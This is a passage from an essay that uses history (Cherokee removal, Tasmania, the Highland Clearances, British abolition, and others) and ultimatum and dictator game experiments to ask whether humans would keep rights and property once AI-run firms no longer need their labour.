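The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, made a closer comparison between two dictatorships, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s. Each then had a single ruler for decades, and both later received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money.

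Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the dangers the rulers faced. A credible threat of revolt can give rulers who want to stay in power a reason to share the money. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south of the country, which gave him good reason to win people over. Omanis' ability to threaten his rule protected them, and that ability didn't depend on the government needing their work.

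Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from a state with advanced AI. A ruler who buys off a rebellious population can return to repression later, and surveillance and cheap drones would make revolt much harder. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China already respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these systems reduce it.

The Gulf states also show that states don't always look after the people who do the work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and make up the great majority of residents, but citizens get the free schooling, subsidies and secure government jobs. A migrant builder contributes much more to the economy than a citizen living on state benefits. But the state can deport the builder, whereas the citizen belongs to a family or tribe whose loyalty the ruler wants to keep.

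### Votes granted under threat of revolt

In the early nineteenth century, most working people in Europe could not vote. Carvalho follows the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argued in 2000 that elites gave up wealth and power to prevent unrest. They also explained why elites would extend the vote instead of handing over money.

Their answer is that the threat is temporary. Suppose a crowd can credibly threaten revolution only one year in ten, and the elite pays it 10 each time, an average of 1 a year. The crowd knows the payments will stop once it goes home. The elite can't credibly promise to keep paying, because it will have no reason to do so in a quiet year. The vote is a more credible promise because it gives poorer people a say over taxes and spending every year, including years when nobody is rioting.

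Elites can take back the right to vote, but only with the help of officials, police and other workers, many of whom could refuse. If machines did these jobs, elites might be able to cancel an election nearly as easily as they can stop a payment.

Fear of revolution doesn't explain every extension of the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, though nobody expected them to revolt. Carvalho also cites other economists who emphasise competition within the elite. A party may give people the vote because it expects their support, as long as elections still decide who governs. People can gain political rights this way even if nobody needs their work.

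### Mass armies, taxes and welfare

War gave governments another reason to bargain with their people. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that European states became more responsive because they relied on their populations for labour, taxes and military service. An army drawn from the whole population fights better if its soldiers are healthy, can read orders and think the country is worth defending, so governments had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. They also had to raise taxes to pay for such armies, and it was hard to ask poor men to risk their lives without taxing the rich.

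States have often expanded rights and welfare during or soon after wars fought with mass armies. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, at the end of the First World War, in which it had conscripted millions of them. It opened its National Health Service in 1948, three years after the Second World War. But Germany introduced health insurance for workers in peacetime, in 1883, when its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, wanted to draw them away from the socialists. A mass army was one source of pressure among several, and its effect is hard to separate from those of strikes and elections.

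The decline of mass armies is more useful than their rise for predicting what AI would do, because we can check whether people kept what they had gained. In 1971, the United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18, after a campaign whose slogan was "old enough to fight, old enough to vote". It ended the draft two years later, and eighteen-year-olds can still vote. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and kept its health service.

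Welfare states have also outlasted the fear of revolution. In Carvalho's account, industrial countries built them to stave off socialist uprisings, and their obligations then grew until they became largely unsustainable. On that account, governments kept expanding pensions and healthcare long after revolution had become unlikely in rich countries, which doesn't fit the prediction that elites will withdraw such benefits once they feel safe. The most likely explanation is that the recipients could vote and were also still workers, customers and taxpayers.

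### When a group lost its use to the state

The samurai, whom Carvalho mentions in a footnote, lost more of their leverage at once. These hereditary Japanese warriors had lived for generations on stipends from their lords. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868 brought a modernising government to power, conscripted peasants with rifles could defeat the country's best swordsmen. The government introduced conscription in 1873. In 1876 it banned most samurai from wearing swords in public and replaced their stipends with government bonds, which paid many of them much less. Some rebelled the next year, and the new army crushed them.

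Within a decade of becoming unnecessary as soldiers, the samurai had lost their legal privileges and much of their income. But the government partly compensated them, and many became officials, policemen and teachers. They could still fight when the government set the terms of this compensation, and they were among the best-educated people in Japan. People who lost their jobs to AI would be in a weaker position if AI could also do every other job.

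Black Americans in the South lost their political rights while others still badly needed their work. After the Civil War, constitutional amendments and federal troops secured the vote for Black men. The last troops stopped protecting Republican state governments in 1877, and over the following decades southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and violence to drive most Black voters from the polls. Landowners needed Black farm workers throughout, but that need didn't protect the workers' votes and gave landowners a reason to keep them powerless. Most got the vote back only after 1965, when the federal government again enforced their right to it.

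The young Americans who escaped the draft had no organised enemy that wanted to take away their votes, whereas Black southerners faced one that controlled the sheriffs and courts. In both cases, whether the right survived depended on whether anyone wanted to take it away and whether anyone with enough force would stop them. If a police force or army were automated, it would matter more who commanded it, because the machines couldn't refuse an order that the public thought illegal unless someone had designed them to.

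## Case histories: North America, Tasmania, the Scottish Highlands and British abolition

Comparisons of cities and states leave out much of what matters to a group that is losing its leverage, such as what it can still refuse and who takes its side. Four histories supply some of this detail. Native Americans began with furs, weapons and land that others wanted. Aboriginal Tasmanians had land that colonists wanted but almost nothing the colonists would pay for. Scottish Highlanders lived under the same law as the landlords who removed them. The Africans on British slave ships had no bargaining power in Britain, yet Britain eventually paid heavily to stop the slave trade.

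### The middle ground

In a 1991 book, the historian Richard White used the term "middle ground" to describe how Europeans and Native peoples dealt with each other around the Great Lakes between 1650 and 1815. French traders wanted beaver furs, and French governors wanted warriors to fight beside them against the British. The Algonquian peoples of the region wanted guns, kettles, cloth and help against the Iroquois.

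Lucas (2020), in *The Middle Ground*, a set of notes on the book, lists White's conditions for such an arrangement: an empire or state meets people who live outside any state, power is roughly balanced, each side needs or wants something the other has, and neither can muster enough force to make the other obey. Deloria (2006), in *What Is the Middle Ground, Anyway?*, quotes the statement that whites "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them".

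The French and the Algonquians did not have to like or even understand each other. Each appealed to what they took to be the other's values, often got them wrong, and together they built new customs on the misunderstandings. After a killing, for example, the French wanted to execute the murderer, while Algonquians expected his people to compensate the victim's relatives with gifts or a captive. Officials and chiefs improvised mixtures of the two. Violence remained common, but both sides had reasons to limit it.

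After Britain defeated France in North America, the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back the customary presents to Native leaders and restricted the supply of gunpowder because he thought they had nobody else to turn to. In 1763 a coalition that included the Odawa leader Pontiac captured most of the British forts in the region. The British brought back the presents, and the Crown forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachians. Native peoples had lost their main outside option, but for a time their ability to retaliate still won them concessions.

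The peace treaty after the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States finally ended a system in which Native peoples had played European powers against each other, according to the National Park Service's *Erosion of the Middle Ground*. With the British gone, Americans saw little need for Native allies, according to the agency's *Re-drawing the Line*, and farming replaced the old exchange.

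A fur trader needs hunters to stay in the forest and keep hunting, but a farmer wants the forest cleared, so the people who live there are in his way. In the trade-or-take inequality, g fell as the fur trade shrank and S rose as more settlers wanted the land, even though the Native peoples of the region had not become worse hunters or less reliable partners.

Deloria doubts that the idea of a middle ground applies to many other times and places, because it depends on a rough equality of power. The idea might describe an early period in which people and AI systems could each do the other serious harm, but it gives no reason to expect that trade would protect people after that.

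### Raid or trade

The early United States mostly bought Native land because buying was cheaper than fighting. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that the country found an Indian war "too serious a thing to risk" for the sake of a few intruders' settlements. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney modeled this choice in *Raid or Trade?* (1994). They wanted to know why the two sides fought more as time went on, since war hurts both.

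Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes a summary of battle and treaty counts showing that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles rose sharply while treaties stopped.

Part of the explanation is that bargaining became harder. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* says that farming nations in the East had clear claims to land that their neighbours respected, while Plains nations, which followed the bison, found claims harder to enforce. But the more important change was the growth of a standing army, first during the Mexican War of the 1840s and then on a larger scale after the Civil War. When settlers relied on local militias, they had to risk their own lives to take land. With a standing army, they could lobby Washington to send soldiers,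 whose careers benefited from fighting. In 1866 General William Sherman complained that he couldn't see how to make "a decent excuse for an Indian war".

The inequality assumes that the robber who gets the loot also pays for the fight. In the American West, settlers and railway companies got the land while taxpayers paid for the army. A raid could therefore benefit the people who asked for it even when it cost the country more than it brought in. An AI-run firm that could call on publicly funded police or soldiers to clear land would have the same advantage.

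The counts make the early period look fairer than it was. Treaties stopped partly because Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, after the United States had ratified about 368 of them, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. According to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains, land became a buyer's market after 1812, and in many cases the government got consent to treaties only through fraud and duress. Wood (1992) concludes in *The elasticity of force* that the government used its military strength to lower the price it paid.

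In 1851, the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold the US government 24 million acres for $1,410,000, about six cents an acre. The government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre for public land. The Independent Institute recounts that the government then failed to pay what it owed, and that in 1862, after a crop failure, the hungry Santee tried to take their land back by force. They lost within weeks, and the authorities hanged 38 of them.

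Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, used software to compare the wording of about 600 treaties and later agreements from 1784 to 1911, and ranked them by how harsh their demands were. The terms became harsher in the 1820s, when treaties still far outnumbered battles, so the number of treaties is a poor measure of bargaining power. As the United States grew stronger, Native nations got worse deals before the large-scale wars began.

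Spirling found little change after 1871, when the House of Representatives gained a say over agreements that presidents and the Senate had previously controlled. He concludes that particular institutions make little difference to the weaker party when the other side's power is overwhelming. His evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the reform only changed which American politicians negotiated and gave Native nations no vote or veto.

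### Cherokee removal

Adam Smith hoped that trade would spread knowledge until weaker peoples could make stronger ones respect their rights. The Cherokee of Georgia and nearby states learned a great deal from their neighbours. By the late 1820s they had a written language, a newspaper, courts and a constitution modelled on the American one. Wishart (1995), in *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal*, examined the records and found that most Cherokee households produced more food than they needed, although supporters of removal had said the Cherokee had made little progress as farmers.

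None of this made the Cherokee's neighbours depend on them. Georgians wanted the land for cotton, and in 1829 prospectors found gold on it. The Cherokee could refuse to sell, and their constitution of 1827 declared their boundaries permanent. Georgia responded by extending its laws over their territory. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which let the president exchange land west of the Mississippi for Native land in the East. The House approved it by 102 votes to 97. In *Unworthy republic*, Saunt stresses how contested the policy was and how much it owed to southern slave owners and Wall Street finance.

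The Cherokee also used American law. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but neither Georgia nor President Andrew Jackson acted on the ruling. Three years later a small Cherokee faction signed a treaty giving up the land. Its preamble, reproduced by AccessGenealogy, describes the Cherokee as "anxious to make arrangements" with the government. The elected chief, John Ross, protested with a petition with more than 15,000 names, but the Senate approved the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 the army forced out most of those who had stayed.

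Historians commonly say that 4,000 Cherokee died as a result of their removal. Gregg and Wishart (2012), in *The price of Cherokee removal*, put the number considerably lower. They still estimate that removal cost the Cherokee more, as a share of a year's output, than any major war has cost the American population.

Americans were divided over removal, and many of its opponents were churchgoers who petitioned Congress on behalf of people they would never meet. The Cherokee had the sympathy of this minority, a favourable court judgment and a signed promise from the stronger side, but nobody with soldiers was willing to use them against Georgia.

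In Michigan, by contrast, officials moved only 651 people west out of a Native population of roughly 8,000. About 6,000 still lived there in 1850, some of them on land they had bought at public sales with savings from treaty payments. Settlers had less use for most of that land than for cotton fields and gold mines. Owning land under the settlers' own law may also have helped Native people stay, but there was no gold rush to show whether their titles would have held when settlers wanted the land more.

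### Whether removal was a mistake for the United States

Assadi argues for giving AI systems property rights because robbery harms everyone's confidence. The United States' robbery of the Cherokee is a challenge for this argument, and he responds that removal was irrational. Jefferson's earlier plan was to encourage Native nations to take up intensive farming, so that they would need much less land and could give up the rest. Assadi told Filan that they might have needed only 10% of their land, and that the plan was working with the Cherokee until settlers invaded their land and Jackson broke the government's promises. Nations further west then had good reason not to trust the United States, which made later wars longer and more expensive.

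Indian removal was expensive. According to *‘Unworthy Republic’ Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*, a review of Saunt's book, the government budgeted $500,000 for the whole policy and spent about $75 million. Gregg and Wishart estimate that American taxpayers bore about 44% of the total social cost of removing the Cherokee. The largest cost to the Cherokee was land that nobody paid them for.

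Removal could be a bad bargain for the country and still an excellent one for the voters who demanded it, so these figures don't show that its supporters made a mistake. A Georgian who got a farm or a gold claim in the state's land lotteries paid only a tiny part of that 44%. Taxpayers elsewhere and the Cherokee bore most of the cost. Anderson and McChesney found the same split between those who gain and those who pay in the use of the army.

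Assadi's claim about trust is also hard to reconcile with the fact that Native nations in the West kept signing treaties for another three decades. Slate's *The True Cost of the Louisiana Purchase* (2017) maps 222 transfers of land to the United States between 1803 and 1970 in the territory west of the Mississippi. The government paid about $2.6 billion for them, including later legal settlements, which was far less than the land was worth. These nations may well have distrusted every promise, but by then no rival empire would buy their land or arm them, and settlers were coming anyway.

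So a robber loses something by frightening onlookers only if they can respond. Refusing to deal, moving their money and fighting all require some bargaining power. The western nations could fight, and some did so with great success for a while, which supports part of Assadi's argument. But battles also became more common because the army had grown and the frontier had reached new peoples, and Spirling's evidence shows that terms had already worsened before removal. Nobody has separated these causes well enough to say how many battles resulted from broken promises to the Cherokee.

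Removal seems to have done little to frighten white landowners and investors, the onlookers whose confidence mattered most to the American economy. They could clearly distinguish themselves from the victims, and some of them lent money for the land purchases that followed.

I also doubt that Jefferson's plan was working the way Assadi suggests. It depended on successful farmers willingly giving up their surplus land, but the Cherokee became successful farmers and decided to keep theirs.

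### Tasmania

Assadi says that conquerors rarely take everything. He mentions the Aztec royal family, who became Spanish nobles, and the rulers of Hyderabad, who kept their lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948. He also says the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their fields into pasture, until an adviser pointed out that farmers left alive would pay taxes. In all three cases the conquered had something to offer, since Spain and Britain used local rulers to help them govern and the Mongols wanted revenue. The examples give no reason to expect similar restraint toward people the conqueror has no use for.

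Tasmania, then called Van Diemen's Land, comes closer to that condition, and Assadi considers it the most plausible case of total expropriation that was clearly profitable. The British arrived in 1803, when a few thousand Aboriginal people lived on the island. At first the two groups traded a little. Seal hunters on the northern coast, for example, exchanged dogs and flour for skins and the labour of Aboriginal women, though they abducted some of the women. But seals soon became scarce, and the colony already had convicts to do its work.

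In the 1820s Tasmania's colonial government gave free settlers large grants of grassland. By 1830 the island had around a million sheep, grazing on what had been Aboriginal hunting grounds. The fighting that followed, from the mid-1820s to 1832, is known as the Black War. Historians such as Lyndall Ryan and Nicholas Clements have reconstructed it from official letters, newspapers and settlers' diaries. Between 600 and 900 Aboriginal people and more than 200 colonists died. The Aboriginal death toll is much less certain, because colonists who killed people at night in remote camps seldom reported it. Keith Windschuttle argued in 2002 that historians had greatly exaggerated the toll, but most specialists rejected his reading of the sources.

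Even a few hundred Aboriginal Tasmanians could do the colony real damage. They burned huts, speared shepherds and drove settlers off some farms. In 1830 Governor George Arthur sent about 2,200 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the island in a human chain, the Black Line, to drive the remaining Aboriginal people onto a peninsula. The operation reportedly cost about half the colony's annual revenue and captured two people.

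The government then turned to negotiation. At the end of 1831 George Augustus Robinson, a builder whom Arthur employed as a go-between, reached an agreement with the leaders Tongerlongeter and Montpelliatta, who had only 24 followers left. This counts against Assadi's claim that negotiation was impossible because there were no Tasmanian authorities to deal with. Robinson seems to have promised more than the government meant to give. The government shipped about 200 people in all to Flinders Island, in the strait between Tasmania and mainland Australia, where most of them died of respiratory diseases in cold, badly run settlements. In 1846 some of the survivors petitioned Queen Victoria. They said they had given up their country under an agreement, not as prisoners, and had kept their side of it.

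The colonists could therefore find people to bargain with, but once the fighters had laid down their spears, the government lost nothing by breaking its word.

Aboriginal Tasmanians did not die out, though schoolbooks said for generations that they had. Newspapers called Truganini, who died in 1876, the last of her people. Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born on Flinders Island, outlived her by almost 30 years, recorded songs in her own language and had many descendants. Other families descend from Aboriginal women who lived with the sealers. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, although some claims of descent are disputed. The common claim that the islanders had forgotten how to make fire is also doubtful.

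Assadi sees two reasons why Tasmania is a poor guide to AI. The gap in technology was enormous from the start, and the two sides had never shared a system of property. People and AI systems would start out closer in ability and under the same laws.

The Tasmanian case shows that starting under one law, though a real advantage, can protect people very little. Aboriginal people were legally British subjects, and Arthur commissioned picture boards showing a colonist being hanged for killing an Aboriginal man. But the colony hanged four Aboriginal men in the 1820s and never tried a colonist for killing an Aboriginal person during the war. Courts wouldn't hear witnesses who could not swear a Christian oath. Above all, the Crown didn't recognise that Aboriginal people owned any land, so in law the settlers had taken nothing from them. People would be safer than Aboriginal Tasmanians were only if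 AI-run firms kept recognising their property titles and courts kept hearing their complaints.

### The Highland Clearances

Scottish Highlanders had access to the courts and spoke for themselves there, but most had no title to their land. Between about 1750 and 1860, landlords removed tens of thousands of Highlanders, mostly to make room for sheep. These removals are the closest historical case to a firm lawfully replacing people with something more profitable.

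For centuries a clan chief had needed men more than money, because his power depended on how many would fight for him. Clansmen believed their service gave them a lasting right, called *dùthchas* in Gaelic, to live on clan land. Scottish courts had never recognised this right. They treated the chief as the owner of the land and his people as tenants, usually with a short lease or none.

After the failed Jacobite rising of 1745, the British government broke the Highland chiefs' private military power. Chiefs who could no longer raise armies had less reason to keep many tenants on low rents. Over the next decades, many chiefs came to live like other British aristocrats and ran up debts in Edinburgh and London. Sheep farmers from the south then offered them several times the rent their tenants paid.

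The largest removals took place on the Sutherland estate, owned by one of the richest families in Britain. Between 1807 and 1821 the estate's agents moved perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 people from inland valleys to small plots on the coast. Patrick Sellar, an agent who had also leased some of the land for his own sheep, stood trial in 1816 over deaths during an eviction, and a jury acquitted him. The evictions were legal. In 1792, when people in Ross-shire tried to drive the sheep out, soldiers stopped them.

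Highlanders could still offer two things that others wanted, military service and labour. The British army recruited heavily among them during the wars with France, and some landlords promised land to families whose sons enlisted. Landlords on the western coast and islands also made fortunes from kelp, seaweed that tenants gathered and burned to make an alkali for glass and soap. These landlords divided their land into plots, called crofts, too small to feed a family, so that tenants would have to work in kelp production. When many tried to leave for North America instead, landlords lobbied for an 1803 law, ostensibly to protect passengers' health, that made the voyage much more expensive.

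After the wars the army needed fewer men, and in the 1820s cheaper imports ruined the kelp trade. Some landlords who had tried to keep people from emigrating now paid for their passage to Canada, and evicted those who refused to go. The Highlanders' treatment closely followed their usefulness. Landlords who needed kelp workers kept them poor and made it hard for them to leave, like the Estonian lords who needed serfs, but wanted them gone once they no longer needed them.

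Historians disagree about how much choice the landlords had. Eric Richards emphasised that the Highland population was growing on very poor land and that many estates were close to bankruptcy. The Sutherland family also spent large sums on harbours and coastal villages, so greed alone doesn't explain what they did. But the richest landlords could have afforded to move people more slowly, and tenants could not force them to.

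The chiefs also provide evidence on whether owners would look after people they felt connected to. Many shared a surname with the tenants they evicted and came from families that had led them for generations. Some delayed, and a few nearly ruined themselves by refusing to clear their land. Most eventually cleared it or sold to someone who did. Affection influenced how soon and how gently people lost their homes, but owners in debt found it hard to keep turning down much higher rents.

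When disease destroyed the Highland potato crop in 1846, the Free Church of Scotland, a national relief fund, the government and some landlords supplied food, and far fewer people starved than in Ireland. But the landlords concluded that they might have to feed these tenants again. Because tenants who could pay no rent and might need relief had become a cost, many landlords evicted them over the next ten years.

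Crofters gained lasting protection through politics. In the early 1880s crofters on Skye and elsewhere refused to pay rent and fought off police, and journalists reported this to sympathetic readers in the cities. An 1884 reform gave many crofters the vote, and at the next election they elected several of their own candidates to Parliament. The Crofters Act of 1886 gave them security of tenure, let a public body set fair rents and allowed them to leave their crofts to their heirs. The act made something like *dùthchas* law, but it came more than a century after the first clearances, too late to help those who had already gone. Sheep farming had also become much less profitable by then, so landlords had less to lose.

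The people evicted earlier could at least go to Glasgow's factories or to farms in Canada, where someone wanted their work. Some of those farms were on land that Native peoples had recently lost. A tenant evicted to make room for computers would have the same legal position as a crofter before 1886, but if machines did every job in the city, she would have nowhere comparable to go.

### British abolition of the slave trade

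In the years before 1807, British ships carried more captives across the Atlantic than those of any other country. Historians estimate that captives rose up on about one voyage in ten, which forced owners to pay for extra crew and guns. But the captives had no vote in Britain, sold nothing there and could not refuse work without risking a flogging or death. Parliament banned the slave trade anyway in 1807, and Britain spent the next 60 years trying to stop other countries from carrying it on.

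The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the whole effort cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that Britain lost some 5,000 lives. That is more than twice the share of income that the United Nations asks rich countries to give in aid. Naval patrols account for only a small part of the estimate, which also includes business that British shippers and planters lost to foreign rivals and the higher price that British families paid for sugar. Estimating such losses requires guessing how trade would have developed otherwise, so 1.8% is a rough figure. Even if the true cost was half as large, the effort would be hard to explain as a disguised way of making money.

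The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up the slave trade and then slavery because the West Indian sugar colonies were declining and industrial capitalism had outgrown them. In 1977 Seymour Drescher replied with figures showing that the colonies and the slave trade were still thriving when Parliament banned the trade. Most historians now accept that abolition went against Britain's immediate economic interest, though many still think industrial growth made it easier to afford.

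The pressure for abolition came from outside the slave trade. Nine of the twelve men who founded the main abolition committee in 1787 were Quakers, and evangelical Anglicans such as William Wilberforce led the campaign in Parliament. Liverpool, the chief slaving port, petitioned against abolition. A few people with direct experience of the trade helped the campaign. Olaudah Equiano, who wrote that slavers had kidnapped him as a child, published a bestselling account of his life in 1789 and toured the country with it. Although enslaved people had no custom to withdraw, he also appealed to British commercial interests, arguing that free Africans would become eager customers for British manufactures.

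Opponents of slavery boycotted West Indian sugar in 1791 and 1792 to put market pressure on the planters on behalf of the slaves. The pamphleteer William Fox calculated that a family that used five pounds of sugar a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by giving it up for 21 months. By one campaigner's estimate, 300,000 people joined the boycott. It probably didn't hurt the planters much. Slaves had rebelled in August 1791 in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that produced more sugar than any other, and the loss of supply raised the price sharply. The boycott probably had more effect on politics. It let women and poor men, who couldn't vote, take part in the campaign every day by going without sugar, and in 1792 some 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade.

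The revolt in Saint-Domingue both helped and hurt the campaign. It showed that enslaved people could destroy the richest colony in the world, and Britain lost thousands of soldiers trying to conquer it. But it also helped planters portray abolitionists as dangerous radicals, and the campaign stalled for more than a decade. Revolt had a clearer effect on slavery itself, which continued in the British colonies after 1807. In the winter of 1831–32, tens of thousands of slaves rebelled in Jamaica. Troops and courts killed more than 500 of them, but many politicians in London concluded that keeping slavery would mean more wars. Parliament voted to end slavery in 1833.

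Kaufmann and Pape attribute abolition mainly to religion and party competition in Parliament. They argue that many abolitionists cared less about Africans as fellow human beings than about cleansing Britain of a national sin that God might punish. These voters mattered because the parties were closely matched, and governments that needed their support passed costly laws in return. In 1806, campaigners won a ban on supplying slaves to foreign colonies by presenting it as a way to hurt Britain's enemies in wartime, which removed a large part of the trade before the main vote.

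Parliament was willing to override the planters' interests, but not to abolish slavery without paying them for the people they claimed to own. The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 gave slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. It gave the slaves nothing and made most of them work for their former owners for several more years.

Abolition is strong evidence that people will sometimes make large sacrifices for others who can offer them nothing. The captives had no bargaining power in Britain, but the people who campaigned for them did. They could vote, organise petitions and decide which party governed, and the state they influenced had the strongest navy in the world. If a few people owned the AI that did all the work, this kind of protection would require similar campaigners with influence over those owners or over a government strong enough to restrain them. If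 nobody controlled the AI systems, the campaigners would have to be AI systems themselves.

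## Experiments on how people and AI systems treat the powerless

British families who gave up sugar for the sake of enslaved people got nothing in return. History is a poor guide to how common such people are, because we know most about those who acted. Experimenters can measure this more directly by giving one person power over a stranger's money, varying how the stranger can respond, and recording how much the stranger ends up with.

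### Sharing money with and without a veto

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum such as $10 with an anonymous receiver. Both get what the proposer suggested if the receiver accepts, and nothing if she refuses. *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that proposers offer 40–50% on average. Receivers almost always accept such offers, but they turn down most offers below 20%. People rarely play as if they cared only about money. A receiver who did would accept one cent, and a selfish proposer who expected this would offer no more.

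These refusals make generosity profitable. If the receiver will probably refuse $1, a proposer can expect to earn more by offering $4, so selfish and fair-minded people may make the same offer. The dictator game distinguishes between them by requiring the receiver to accept any offer.

Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, compared the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which the receiver has no veto. When they paid the players, offers differed significantly between the games, so fairness alone couldn't explain what proposers did. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, note that with $10 to divide, 79% of Forsythe's dictators still gave something and 20% gave half. Across many later experiments, dictators give roughly 20% of the money on average. Losing the veto therefore costs the receiver more than half of what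 she would have got. What she still receives looks like the gentle usage that Hume expected for powerless creatures.

Some of that generosity may come from wanting to look good to the experimenters. In a 1994 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, dictators returned their gifts in envelopes so the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what. About two thirds gave nothing. But Bolton and colleagues found no sign in their own experiment that being watched mattered, and suspect that differences in the written instructions explain much of the variation between studies.

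They also found that dictators decide how much to give out of all the money they will handle in a session, not game by game, and that dictators with several recipients make little effort to treat them equally. If AI owners behaved like this, a gift that would be generous to one poor neighbour would be tiny when spread over a million people, and some of them would get nothing.

A right to refuse also gives little protection if the other side loses nothing when it is used. Bolton and Zwick had earlier tested an "impunity game", in which a receiver who refuses loses her own share but the proposer keeps his. Proposers chose between an equal split and one that favoured themselves. In the last five rounds, all proposers always chose the split that favoured themselves, even when it left the receiver only 5%. A worker who turns down a job that a machine would do for the same price is in much the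 same position as that receiver.

### When the dictator can also take

In the standard dictator game, the least generous choice is to give nothing. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, let some dictators take money as well. He paired students at the University of Maryland, gave each student $5, and gave one student in each pair another $5 to share or keep. When dictators could only give, 71% gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other student, 35% gave something. When they could take all of the other student's $5, only 10% gave anything, and the median dictator took $4.50.

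List suggests that people give partly because giving nothing would be the most selfish choice available. Once they can take the other player's money, keeping their own looks like restraint. This is bad news for people who have no bargaining power but still own something, because a stronger party can rob them as well as neglect them. A gift in a game without a taking option is little evidence of whether the giver would respect the recipient's property.

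In the last version of the experiment, both students earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour. Dictators could still take up to $5 from the other student, who could not stop them, but 66% neither gave nor took, 28% took something and 6% gave. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) combined 7,262 decisions from 39 experiments and likewise found that dictators are more generous when the money starts out with the receiver.

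A retired nurse's savings might get the same respect. But dividends from inherited shares in companies where machines do all the work may look more like the windfall that the first dictators in List's experiment took.

### A third player with no say

Werner Güth and Eric van Damme (1998) gave the ultimatum game a third player who could neither make nor refuse offers. The proposer divided the money among all three players, and the responder could accept the division or reject it, leaving everyone with nothing. The main result, according to Riedl and Výrašteková's *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments* (2002), was that neither the proposer nor the responder seemed to care how the third player did.

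The experiment involved 216 Dutch students. Responders who could see their own share received about a third of the money. The third player got less than a tenth when the responder could see every share, and close to the minimum the rules allowed when the responder could see only her own share. Experienced responders never refused a division purely for the third player's sake.

When responders could see only the third player's share, proposers treated the third player at least as well as before and left the responder almost nothing. They seem to have been generous to the powerless player to reassure the responder, who could hurt them. This is an example of third-party confidence, and it helped the third player. But responders used the third player's share only as a clue to their own. When they could see their own share, the third player lost most of this protection. Humans would lose it too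 if AI systems could judge the safety of their own property without looking at how others treated humans.

Other researchers have found the same neglect. In an experiment by Okada and Riedl, proposers readily left one responder out of the bargain when that earned them more, and the other responder didn't punish them. But when both responders had a veto, in Riedl and Výrašteková's game, about half of them took account of the other's share. Some refused offers that gave the other responder too little, and some refused offers that gave her too much.

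Güth and Kocher mention a later version, run through a newspaper, in which players did show some concern for the third player. They also point out that the original third player couldn't even complain. Being able to complain might help, although receivers in the impunity game could refuse an offer in protest and gained nothing by it.

### Having no power and having a little

A veto can also be partial, so that a refusal shrinks both players' shares instead of wiping them out. The receiver's threat is serious if refusing cuts the shares by nine tenths, but weak if it cuts them by one tenth. In *Less power or powerless?*, Handgraaf and colleagues (2008) varied the receiver's power this way in a modified ultimatum game. Offers fell as the receiver got weaker, but rose again when she had no power at all.

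Handgraaf and colleagues explain this by how the person dividing the money sees the situation. He still sees a weak recipient as an opponent and offers her as little as he thinks she will accept, but if she depends on him completely, he feels responsible for her. According to *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings*, Van Dijk and Vermunt had earlier found, similarly, that dictators felt more strongly than ultimatum proposers that they ought to share fairly.

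Receivers didn't expect this. They preferred a little power to none and thought they would receive more with it. People losing their leverage to AI might likewise try to keep what little they have left, and be treated as adversaries because they still have some.

Power may also weaken the feelings that this protection relies on. In an experiment from *Power, distress, and compassion* (2008), people told each other face to face about things that had made them suffer. Listeners with a greater sense of their own power felt less distress and less compassion.

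People may be kinder to a powerless person when they alone are responsible for that person than when they are also bargaining with someone else. This could explain why offers to powerless receivers rose while the third player was neglected. Handgraaf's allocator faces one person, whose payment depends entirely on the allocator. Güth and van Damme's proposer must satisfy a responder who can leave him with nothing, and he can't use money he gives the third player to win her consent. The responder can tell herself that the proposer chose the shares.

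If this explanation is right, a single owner with no rivals might look after people who had no power. AI-run firms competing for land, energy and each other's business would be more like the proposer who has to satisfy a responder, and people would be like the third player.

### Whether trading makes people fairer

If gentle commerce works by shaping character, people who are used to trading should be fairer even to receivers who can't refuse. The best-known evidence comes from *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), for which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues had people play the ultimatum game in 15 small societies of hunters, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers were higher where people traded more and where making a living required more cooperation. Together these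 two factors accounted for about two thirds of the variation between societies.

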